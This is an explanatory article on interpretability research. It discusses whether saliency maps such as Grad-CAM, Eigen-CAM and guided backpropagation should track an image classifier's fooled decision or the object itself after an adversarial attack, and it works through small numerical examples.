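# Should a saliency map follow a fooled network's decision or the object in the image?

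## What a saliency map explains, and what an adversarial example changes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as beagle, crow or ostrich. A saliency map rates each pixel or region of the picture by how much it matters to the network's score for a given class. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers compute these maps for trained networks, often to find out whether a correct answer depends on the object or on something in the background.

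An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while a person sees no relevant difference. After such an attack, a photograph of a crow still shows the crow in the same place, but the network may now classify it as a teapot. Researchers disagree about what a saliency map of that photograph should mark. Some think a good map still marks the crow, while others think a map that marks the same region as before doesn't explain why the network answered "teapot". They disagree partly because they use the word "explanation" for several different things.

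### What goes into a map

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, write a saliency map as a function of an input, a model and an output class. This output class, the explained class, need not be the class that the network predicts. A network with a thousand classes therefore has a thousand maps for every picture. Papers often show just one, either for the correct class or for the top-scoring class. These are usually the same class on a clean picture but differ after a successful attack. Someone who always explains the top-scoring class therefore changes both the input and the explained class when moving from the clean picture to the attacked one, and the change of class alone may make the map look different.

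The score also comes in two forms. The network's last layer gives each class a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of "crow" can therefore rise when the logit for "crow" hasn't changed but the logit for "magpie" has fallen. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated synthetic pictures by maximising a class's logit instead of its probability, because an optimiser could raise the probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. Likewise, a saliency map of a class's logit shows what affects that class's score alone, while a map of its probability also reflects the scores of the other classes.

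Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the gradient map for deep convolutional networks. They started from a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one picture, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values. One backward pass computes them all. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the map uses the largest of the three derivative magnitudes.

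A large value in a gradient map means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". This reading is common but loose, because the derivative measures sensitivity to a hypothetical change. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can shift the score substantially and still have a derivative near zero, if the network's response has flattened out at that point.

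The input-times-gradient map multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear classifier without a constant term, these products are the pixels' contributions, and they add up to the class score. A map satisfies completeness if its values add up to the class score, or to the difference between that score and the score of a baseline input such as a black picture. The input-times-gradient map generally does not satisfy completeness in nonlinear models. For example, the function x₁ × x₂ has the value 1 at the point (1, 1), but both derivatives there are 1, so the map is (1, 1) and adds up to 2.

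Sarpong and Commey use the same function to show how much the map depends on the baseline. They use Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative for each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The baseline (0, 0) gives the map (½, ½), and the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Both maps are correct, because each divides up the difference between the input's score and the score of the baseline used.

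### What an attack changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value within the permitted range. They altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had classified correctly, so that it labeled each one "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

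The direction of the change matters far more than its size. The same researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

An adversarial attack changes the pixel values slightly, but enough to change which logit is highest. It does not change the network's weights or the object in the image. The original class is the object's class, which the network predicted before the attack, and the attack class is the wrong class it predicts afterwards.

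### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two standards for judging an explanation conflict here. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does on a particular input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) still defines faithfulness in nearly those words, and shows that existing measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

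In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers were conflating the two standards and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than none. They also describe an imaginary text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more plausible highlights accompany correct outputs, even though no highlight would reflect how the model reached its output.

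Two of their guidelines apply to attacked pictures. Tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. They should also not rely on human-provided correct labels, because a method should explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. By that standard, the overlap between a heatmap and the crow's outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A high overlap does not count against faithfulness either, because the network may well have used the crow's pixels to arrive at "teapot". Finding out whether it did requires a test on the network itself.

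Stability is a separate property, which many papers call robustness of the explanation. A method is stable if its map changes little when the input changes slightly. A method can be perfectly stable and explain nothing, for example if it returns the same map for every picture.

### Four questions a map can answer

*Where is the object?* Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to coincide with the object's location, so they used their maps to derive boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their network had been trained with image labels only, and their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The correct answer is the object's position in the image, which does not depend on the network and does not change under an attack.

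A network's intermediate layers contain units that respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. A saliency map can show which parts of an image activated these units without showing whether they raised the score of any class. Gu and Tresp found this with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. On a skiing photograph, it marked the skis, the people and the mountain alike. Even this limited interpretation needs caution. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier finding that guided backpropagation gives similar-looking maps when random values replace the network's weights, so its maps may depend more on the image than on anything the network learned.

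A map of a single logit shows what supports a named class, whether that class won or lost. Its weakness is that the same evidence can support many classes. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) objected to ordinary maps for this reason. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments on a network that classifies bird species. In pictures where the second most probable species had a probability above 10%, the ordinary maps for the top two species were quite alike, differing mostly in intensity.

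An explanation of why a network chose one class over another should cite what differs between the two. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a classifier that correctly labels a crow. An explanation of that label could cite beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list is useless for explaining why the label is crow and not magpie, because magpies have beaks and feathers too, but a difference such as the magpie's white colouring would help. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?".

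A contrast map addresses this last question. It shows the evidence for one class over another, obtained by subtracting the second class's map from the first's. Computing a map from the softmax probability has a similar effect. Eriksson and colleagues show that, for most gradient-based methods, this gives the explained class's map minus an average of the other classes' maps, weighted by those classes' probabilities, up to an overall scale. When they computed maps this way, the maps for the top two bird species became almost complementary.

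Miller further divides contrastive questions into two kinds. One can ask why something happened rather than an alternative that did not happen, or why it happened this time when something else happened last time. For an attacked picture, one can ask both why the network answered "teapot" rather than "crow" and why it answered "teapot" this time when it had answered "crow" on a nearly identical picture.

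### The dispute in these terms

The case for keeping the map on the object is based on how little the attack changes. The crow is in the same place, each pixel value is almost the same, and the network's weights are unchanged. If an invisible change moved the map for "crow" to an empty patch of sky, a user would have good reason to distrust the map. The class "crow" may also have lost little of its support, in which case a map that showed its evidence as gone would misdescribe the network. A heatmap centred on a crow, under the label "teapot", also lets the user see immediately that something has gone wrong. Gu and Tresp, who take the other side, grant that it might be considered an advantage if a method still finds the object in an attacked picture.

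The other view is that a saliency map should follow the network's decision. People consult a map to learn why the network gave its answer, and they need this most when the answer is wrong. If a network labels one picture "crow" and a nearly identical one "teapot", a map that is the same for both cannot explain why the labels differ. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, different decisions on similar inputs should get different interpretations, and Gu and Tresp ask this of saliency methods.

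The answer depends largely on what "similar decisions" means. If it means the same top class, then "crow" and "teapot" are different decisions. If it means similar logits, a narrow win for "teapot" may be close to a narrow win for "crow", and the computation behind the two may differ only a little. The assumption doesn't specify which meaning is right. The two sides also sometimes want different things from a map. A map that locates the object should stay the same under attack, while one that contrasts the attack class with the original class should change. The two sides disagree about maps whose makers don't say which question they answer, especially when the makers present a map of a single logit as the reason for the network's decision.

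### An illustration with two features

In this invented example, a linear classifier has two input features, two classes and no constant terms. The weights are (3, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B. The input (1, 1) scores 4 for A and 3 for B, so the answer is A. An attacker lowers the first feature to 0.5 and raises the second to 1.7. A then scores 1.5 + 1.7 = 3.2 and B scores 0.5 + 3.4 = 3.9, so the answer changes to B. The table shows the contribution maps, calculated as input times gradient.

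| Map | Input (1, 1) | Input (0.5, 1.7) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, class A | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient, class B | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Contribution, class A | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1.7) | (−1.5, 0.7) |
| Contribution, class B | (1, 2) | (0.5, 3.4) | (−0.5, 1.4) |
| Contrast, B minus A | (−2, 1) | (−1.0, 1.7) | (1.0, 0.7) |

Each class's gradient map is correctly the same before and after the attack, because a linear classifier's sensitivities are its weights, and the attack did not change them. But someone who displayed the winning class's gradient map would show (3, 1) for the first input and (1, 2) for the second, and might attribute the change to the attack when it came entirely from switching the explained class.

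The contribution maps do change. The largest contribution to A's score moves from the first feature to the second, and B's score comes to depend almost entirely on the second. Neither map alone shows why B outscored A, because each covers only one score.

The contrast does show that the network answers B because of the second feature. On the changed input, B minus A is (−1.0, 1.7), which adds up to B's lead of 0.7. The first feature still favours A by 1.0, but the second favours B by 1.7.

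The decision flipped because the contrast changed by (1.0, 0.7), which adds up to 1.7, the full swing from A leading by 1 to B leading by 0.7. The first feature still counts against B, but by 1.0 less than before, so it contributed more to the swing than the second. This explanation of the flip ranks the two features in the opposite order from the explanation of the decision itself. Both explanations are correct, and they answer Miller's two questions.

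Software commonly rescales a map before drawing it, which preserves the relative values but loses the overall size. In the example, dividing each contribution map for the changed input by its total gives roughly (0.47, 0.53) for A and (0.13, 0.87) for B. The scores of 3.2 and 3.9 are lost, so a reader can't tell from these two maps which class won.

### From two features to 150,528

Changes of 0.5 and 0.7 to features that started at 1 would be easy to see. Real attacks typically spread much smaller changes over many values, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed how these changes add up in a linear score. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the number of values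 times the average size of a weight. If ε is 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, the score for a picture of this size rises by about 590 times that average size.

To make B overtake A, the attacker moves each feature in the direction given by the sign of B's weight minus A's. In the two-feature example, these differences are −2 and 1, so the attacker has to lower the first feature and raise the second, each by just over a third.

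It is debatable whether this adding-up is the real cause of adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes this and attributes them to class boundaries that lie too close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. Whatever the cause, very small changes can be enough. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in two-class convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step usually finds an adversarial example, under mild conditions on the network and the input. The distance required is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values. For 150,528 values, that square root is about 388.

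This spreading is a problem for saliency maps. When every value contributes a little to the change in the contrast, no single region of the picture explains the flip. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They reported that a person could not readily see that the perturbation had anything to do with 3s and 7s. A faithful map of why those decisions flipped would be spread over the image in proportion to the weights, and people might well find it implausible.

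Some attacks are less diffuse. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that changing only a subset of the pixels can also work, which would give a map specific pixels to mark. There is also evidence that perturbations can contain recognisable shapes. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture and found features of another class, in one case a frog. They averaged the perturbations to remove noise and fill in incomplete information, so a map of one network's decision on one attacked picture may show the frog much less clearly, if at all.

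## The dog and cat that Grad-CAM still found when the network saw an airliner

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for making saliency maps. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, still call it the most used tool for convolutional image classifiers. The 2016 paper includes a short test on a photograph of a dog and a cat that had been altered to fool the network. The network classified the photograph as an airliner, but the maps for the dog and the cat still marked the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues counted this in the method's favour.

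### How Grad-CAM makes a map

VGG-16, the network in this test, starts with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly it responded at each position. The last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. Dense layers then combine these values into one logit per class. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to fairly abstract things, such as parts of objects, while its feature maps still preserve location.

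For a class c with logit yᶜ, and feature maps A¹, A² and so on, the computation has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of yᶜ with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average these derivatives over the positions of each feature map. The average for map k is its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, which gives Σₖ αₖAᵏ.
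4. Set all negative values to zero.

Software then enlarges the 14-by-14 result to the size of the picture and rescales it for display. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the fourth step, their error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They think the negative values tend to belong to other objects in the picture.

### The airliner test

VGG-16 gave the original photograph a probability of 0.40 for "boxer" and a lower one for "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues then altered the photograph imperceptibly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. On the altered photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat.

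The Grad-CAM paper concludes that the method is robust to adversarial noise, and its abstract lists this among the method's merits. The only evidence it shows is this photograph of the dog and cat.

### Why the maps could stay on the animals

The network may still have retained some trace of the animals despite giving them such small probabilities. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits. The boxer's probability was 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and the airliner's was nearly 1, so the boxer logit was about 46 below the airliner logit. The tiger cat logit was about 37 below.

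The probabilities alone don't determine the logits' values. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The boxer logit might have stayed at 15 while the airliner logit rose to 61, or it might have dropped to −20 with the airliner logit at 26. Grad-CAM differentiates only the boxer logit to make the boxer map, so a rise in the airliner logit does not enter the calculation.

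In a made-up example, a network has two feature maps, and a picture has two regions, a dog and some sky. The boxer logit is the sum of the values in the first feature map, which responds to dogs. The airliner logit is 20 times the sum of the values in the second. On the clean picture, the first feature map is (10, 0) and the second is (0.1, 0.1). An attack leaves the first unchanged and raises the second to (1.4, 1.4).

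| | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer logit | 10 | 10 |
| Airliner logit | 4 | 56 |
| Boxer probability | 0.998 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Grad-CAM map for boxer (dog, sky) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Grad-CAM map for airliner (dog, sky) | (2, 2) | (28, 28) |

The boxer map correctly stays the same here, because the attack did not change the evidence for "boxer". The probability of "boxer" collapsed only because the airliner logit rose by 52.

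It is unclear whether the real photograph was like this, because Selvaraju and colleagues give probabilities and not logits. But the probabilities do show how much the classes changed relative to one another. On the clean photograph "boxer" had 0.40, so no other class could have had more than 0.60, or led "boxer" by more than about 0.4 logits. The attack must therefore have raised "airliner" by more than 45 logits relative to "boxer". "Boxer" had also led "tiger cat" by roughly one logit, and after the attack it trailed by almost nine. Neither change is visible in the two maps.

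One reason is that Grad-CAM maps are rescaled for display, so the heatmap would look the same even if an attack halved every value in the boxer map. But the size of the values is informative, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it in a pointing test elsewhere in the same paper. They made maps for a network's top five classes and rejected a class as absent if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this test, against 60.30% for a rival method. Comparing the boxer map's highest value before and after the attack would have shown whether the evidence for "boxer" had weakened.

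Showing the maps for the clean and attacked pictures on a shared scale would also have helped. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) drew maps for successive layers of a network, rescaling each layer first by its own range and then by the range of all layers together. One early layer looked strong on its own scale but faint on the common one.

### The choice of logits over probabilities

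The result also depends on the first step of the method, which uses the logit and not the probability. As Eriksson and colleagues found for most gradient-based methods, a probability map subtracts the other classes' maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the exact form for Grad-CAM. Before the step that removes negative values, the map for class c is

p_c × Σₖ p_k (M_c − M_k),

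where M_c and M_k are the ordinary logit maps, p_c and p_k are the probabilities, and the sum runs over all the other classes.

On the attacked photograph, "airliner" has almost all the probability, so the formula for "boxer" reduces to the boxer map minus the airliner map, multiplied by 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. Rescaling removes that factor and leaves the difference between the two maps. In the invented network this difference is (10, 0) minus (28, 28), or (−18, −28). Both values are negative, so Grad-CAM's last step would leave a blank map. The same network and picture therefore give either a boxer map on the dog or an empty one, depending on which score the user differentiates.

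There are arguments for using either logits or probabilities. In one of Cai's examples, the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture, and the probability map did not. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, partly because two networks can behave identically near an input and still have very different logit gradients. They make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is very confident. Cai gives the example of an axolotl that a network recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, where only the logit map highlighted the animal. Attacked pictures often have very confident wrong answers, so logits were a reasonable choice for the airliner test. But this choice means the test showed only that the maps for two logits were stable, which is a narrower finding than robustness to adversarial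 noise in general.

### Which classes the maps explained

The figure's Grad-CAM maps are for "boxer" and "tiger cat", both of which the network had rejected. They show what in the image supports each of those classes. The figure includes no map for "airliner", so it doesn't explain why the network chose that class.

Selvaraju and colleagues could have drawn a map for the airliner class, but for the attacked photograph they mapped only the classes that were present. In the experiment just before this one, they studied ordinary mistakes by VGG-16 and drew maps for both the correct class and the predicted class. The predicted class's map was the useful one because it often made a strange answer understandable. An airliner map might have covered the animals as well, which would suggest that the attack had turned their pixels into evidence for an airliner. It might also have covered the background,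 or the whole image. The boxer and tiger cat maps are compatible with all of these possibilities.

Cai argues that evaluators should normally explain the predicted class, partly because users often don't know the right label. In his example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the saliency map for "hammerhead" highlights only the tail. A user who sees this has a reason to doubt the answer and a hint about what caused it.

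The map can mislead even as an explanation of the "boxer" score, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. A region can therefore light up because a filter responded there, even if the later layers didn't use that region. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed multiplying derivatives and feature values position by position instead.

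Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 whose output cannot depend on the bottom 54 of a picture's 224 rows. The network still had the right class among its top five answers 87.0% of the time. They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the unused band and another of the same kind above it. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared values, about 22% of the Grad-CAM map was in the unused band, where a faithful map would have nothing. The position-by-position method put exactly zero there.

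So the boxer map could mark the dog partly because dog-sensitive filters responded to it, whatever the boxer logit depended on. One could check this by covering the dog in the attacked photograph and seeing whether the boxer logit falls. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,510 ordinary photographs, but not on attacked ones. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's values and the effect of covering each patch was 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

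### The best case for the result

Still, the maps from the airliner test suggest that the network continued to respond to the dog even though it gave "boxer" a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Someone who looked only at the network's output might miss this. If the evidence for "boxer" did survive, the maps that Selvaraju and colleagues praised for their stability were accurately showing that evidence.

The photograph is also a harder test than one with a single object, because a method that marks whatever is in the foreground would give the same map for both classes. Grad-CAM located the dog and the cat separately, even though the network predicted neither. Not every method produces such class-specific maps. Guided backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" even on the unaltered photograph.

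Surviving evidence also gives anyone investigating the failure a reason to examine how the network weighed its evidence, not only whether it detected the dog, and it may help to correct the answer. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes a defence that needs to locate the object in a picture whose top class is probably wrong. The defence combines information from all the classes into a single map, so that one wrong class does less damage. The paper also reports that in 38% of cases the attack class was the network's second choice on the clean picture. If those two classes are similar, such as two breeds of dog, a map that highlights the dog may well explain both answers correctly, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the wrong answer is an airliner.

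### Eigen-CAM, a map without a class

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) takes the idea of following the object further by using no class at all. Muhammad and Yeasin wanted maps that would still be right when the classifier was wrong. Like Grad-CAM, their method takes a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, but it computes the weights from the feature maps themselves, without any logit or gradient.

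For VGG-16, the feature maps form a matrix O with 196 rows, one per position, and 512 columns, one per feature map. Its singular value decomposition is O = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V, v₁, gives the weights, and the map is Ov₁. This map has the largest sum of squares of any weighted sum of the columns whose weight vector has the same length. It is the first principal component and shows where the layer's dominant pattern of activity lies. Each picture has only one such map, whatever the class.

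Muhammad and Yeasin attacked VGG-16 with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter the network's answer. In the two photographs they show before and after the attack, the Eigen-CAM maps were almost identical, while the Grad-CAM maps changed. This seems to contradict the airliner test, and later measurements also conflict with it. Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, found that Grad-CAM maps shifted consistently under attack in several networks, including VGG-16.

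The results may conflict because the maps explain different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues chose "boxer" and "tiger cat" for the attacked photograph. Muhammad and Yeasin print the original label and the attack class with their pictures, but they do not state which one the Grad-CAM maps explain. They probably used the top-scoring class each time, since they complain that Grad-CAM and similar methods assume a correct decision and give "wrong or distorted" maps otherwise. If so, the change of class alone could have shifted the maps. Eigen-CAM does not use a class, so its stability is weak evidence of how it would compare with Grad-CAM if Grad-CAM's class were kept the same.

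The complaint about distorted maps is also based on the assumption that a map should find the labelled object. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a score of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, and they credit Eigen-CAM with finding the collie. If the map is meant to explain the "dogsled" prediction, highlighting a sled would not be a distortion.

Muhammad and Yeasin infer from the steady maps that adversarial noise mainly affects the dense layers, but the invented network shows why this does not follow. Its Eigen-CAM map is about (10.0, 0.0) on the clean picture and (10.1, 0.2) on the attacked one, a difference no viewer could see. Yet the attack worked entirely by changing a feature map that was too weak to affect the dominant pattern but had a large weight in the airliner logit.

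Eigen-CAM doesn't take a class, which is a handicap even on clean pictures if they contain more than one object. When Kaczmarek and colleagues asked for a map of the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog. The second principal component may pick out the other animal, but the user then has to know which component belongs to which. On the two sets of pictures from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Eigen-CAM put 52% and 56% of its map in the band that the network could not use. A flat map would score 49% on their measure.

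When an image contains a single object, the dominant pattern usually belongs to the predicted class, and Eigen-CAM does well. Arrighi and colleagues deleted pixels in the order of each map's values and tracked the predicted class's score. On this test, where lower is better, Eigen-CAM scored 0.18 and Grad-CAM 0.17 for a conventionally trained network on 50 ImageNet classes. They could not test whether Eigen-CAM responds to a change of class, because it produces only one map per image. A successful attack separates the predicted class from the dominant object, so good scores on clean pictures don't justify trusting an Eigen-CAM map to explain the prediction for an attacked picture.

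## The panda classified as a busby: an attack used to test the explanation method

Two years after the airliner test, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attacked a picture of a panda and drew the opposite conclusion from maps that stayed the same. They argued that if the network's answer changes but the map hardly does, the map does not explain the answer.

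The paper is about guided backpropagation and an older method called DeconvNet. Both give much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient map, which tends to look like scattered dots, but the pictures are nearly the same for every class. The attack was one of several tests of the paper's theory about why this happens.

### Three rules for a ReLU unit

A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive, and zero otherwise. All three methods make a map by passing a signal back through the network, from the logit of the explained class to the pixels. They differ in what they pass back through each ReLU unit. Let y be the unit's input when the network processed the picture, and R the backward signal that reaches the unit from the layers above.

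- The plain gradient passes R on if y is positive. This gives the true derivative.
- DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive, whatever y was.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

| y | R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When y is 2 and R is −3, the unit is active but counts against the class, because a larger output would lower the logit. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both discard this negative signal. That is a serious loss if the aim is to tell classes apart, since a unit that supports one class may count against another.

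### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie and colleagues proved their main theorem for a small network with an input layer, a convolutional layer with N filters followed by ReLU units, and a dense layer that produces the logits. All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. If N is large enough, guided backpropagation from any logit approximately returns the input picture.

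The proof considers one small patch of the picture at a time. Let p be the patch, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects this filter's response at the patch to the chosen logit. Before rescaling, the patch's contribution to the map is

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · p > 0.

1. The condition wᵢ · p > 0 keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch.
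2. Averaged over all N filters, with the inactive ones counted as zero, the components at right angles to the patch cancel out. What remains is c/√(2π) times p/‖p‖, which has the direction of the patch.
3. The positive parts of the weights vᵢ also average c/√(2π), whichever class the logit belongs to.
4. The sum is therefore close to N × c²/(2π) × p/‖p‖, which does not depend on the class.

Putting the overlapping patches back in place reconstructs the picture. Dividing by ‖p‖ evens out the patches' lengths, so the reconstruction is close to the original only if those lengths were already similar, as the proof assumes.

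The plain gradient also keeps the negative vᵢ. These weights average to zero, so the patch cancels out too and the map is close to random noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, because it includes filters that point away from the patch. With a max-pooling layer, however, it behaves much like guided backpropagation, because max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and most of those responses come from active units.

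Small filters make the recovery easier. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture of a tabby cat than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

### From random weights to trained ones

Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained networks, which the theorem does not cover. Many filters in a trained first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges produce little activation and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers filter out more patches, often those in the background. The map therefore recovers part of the picture, mostly the outlines of the object.

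To explain why the class makes so little difference, they compared the weights feeding two randomly chosen units in the first dense layer of VGG-16 and found very similar histograms. They inferred that working back from any unit in that layer gives almost the same picture, so any class's map is a weighted average of near-identical pictures. The inference is approximate, because two units can have the same histogram of weights but apply those weights to different inputs.

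A more direct experiment supports the conclusion. It used VGG-16 with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights in the later layers. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random. A network with random dense layers can't classify anything, so a map that barely depends on those layers leaves out much of how the network reaches its answer.

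### Two classes, 10,000 pictures

Nie and colleagues also measured how much the maps depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed maps for two randomly chosen logits and took the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

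Because the picture stays the same and only the explained class changes, a small distance between the maps is good evidence that a method ignores the class. A large distance is harder to interpret. The plain gradient also had a large distance in the random network, where its maps look like noise and the logits have nothing to do with pandas or cats. Its maps differ there because the logits have different derivatives, but the distance doesn't show whether either map marks useful evidence. Two unrelated noise maps, each scaled to length 1, would be about 1.41 apart, compared with 0 for identical maps.

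*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) makes a similar comparison and reports a similar case. Deep Taylor Decomposition, another method with modified backward rules, had a larger average distance than guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. But its maps for a dog and a cat in the same picture were very similar, and the paper categorizes it as class-insensitive.

### The attack on the panda

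Nie and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount to increase the network's error. The network classified the original picture as a panda and the altered one as a busby, a tall fur hat worn by soldiers. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

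They reasoned that a class-sensitive map should change drastically, because the attack had changed both the predicted class and the states of ReLU units in the intermediate layers. A method that merely recovers the image should give nearly the same map, because the image had hardly changed. They concluded that the plain gradient highlights pixels that matter to the decision and that the other two methods only recover the image, at least in part.

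But both the picture and the class being explained changed. By default, they computed maps for the class with the highest logit, so the clean picture apparently got a panda map and the altered one a busby map. Separating the two effects would also require a busby map of the clean picture and a panda map of the altered one.

The ReLU states don't settle the question either, because an attack can change the network's answer without switching any ReLU units on or off or changing which responses max-pooling selects. In a network like VGG-16, the plain gradient for a fixed class then stays the same. In the earlier two-feature example, both scores stay positive, so if each passed through a ReLU unit, neither unit would switch off. Each class's gradient would be the same before and after the attack, but the winning class's map would change from (3, 1) to (1, 2) because a different class wins.

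The experiment also has no control for the noisiness of the plain gradient. A saliency map can change a great deal while the network's decision stays the same. A random change to the image of the same size as the attack that left the classification as "panda" would have shown how much the map changes in that case. The published result is a single picture, judged by eye.

### What an unmoved map shows

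If users present a method's saliency maps as explanations of the network's decision, the maps have to change when the decision does. A map that stays the same after the attack changes the decision counts against the method.

A faithful map doesn't have to change everywhere when the network's decision changes, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* about networks whose upper layers have been randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to part of a picture, such as the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either. A faithful map should therefore leave that area blank whatever the upper layers do. The same applies to maps for different classes, because the classes share all the layers below the last. Faithful maps for "panda" and "busby" could overlap considerably, and one black-and-white patch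 of fur might support both classes.

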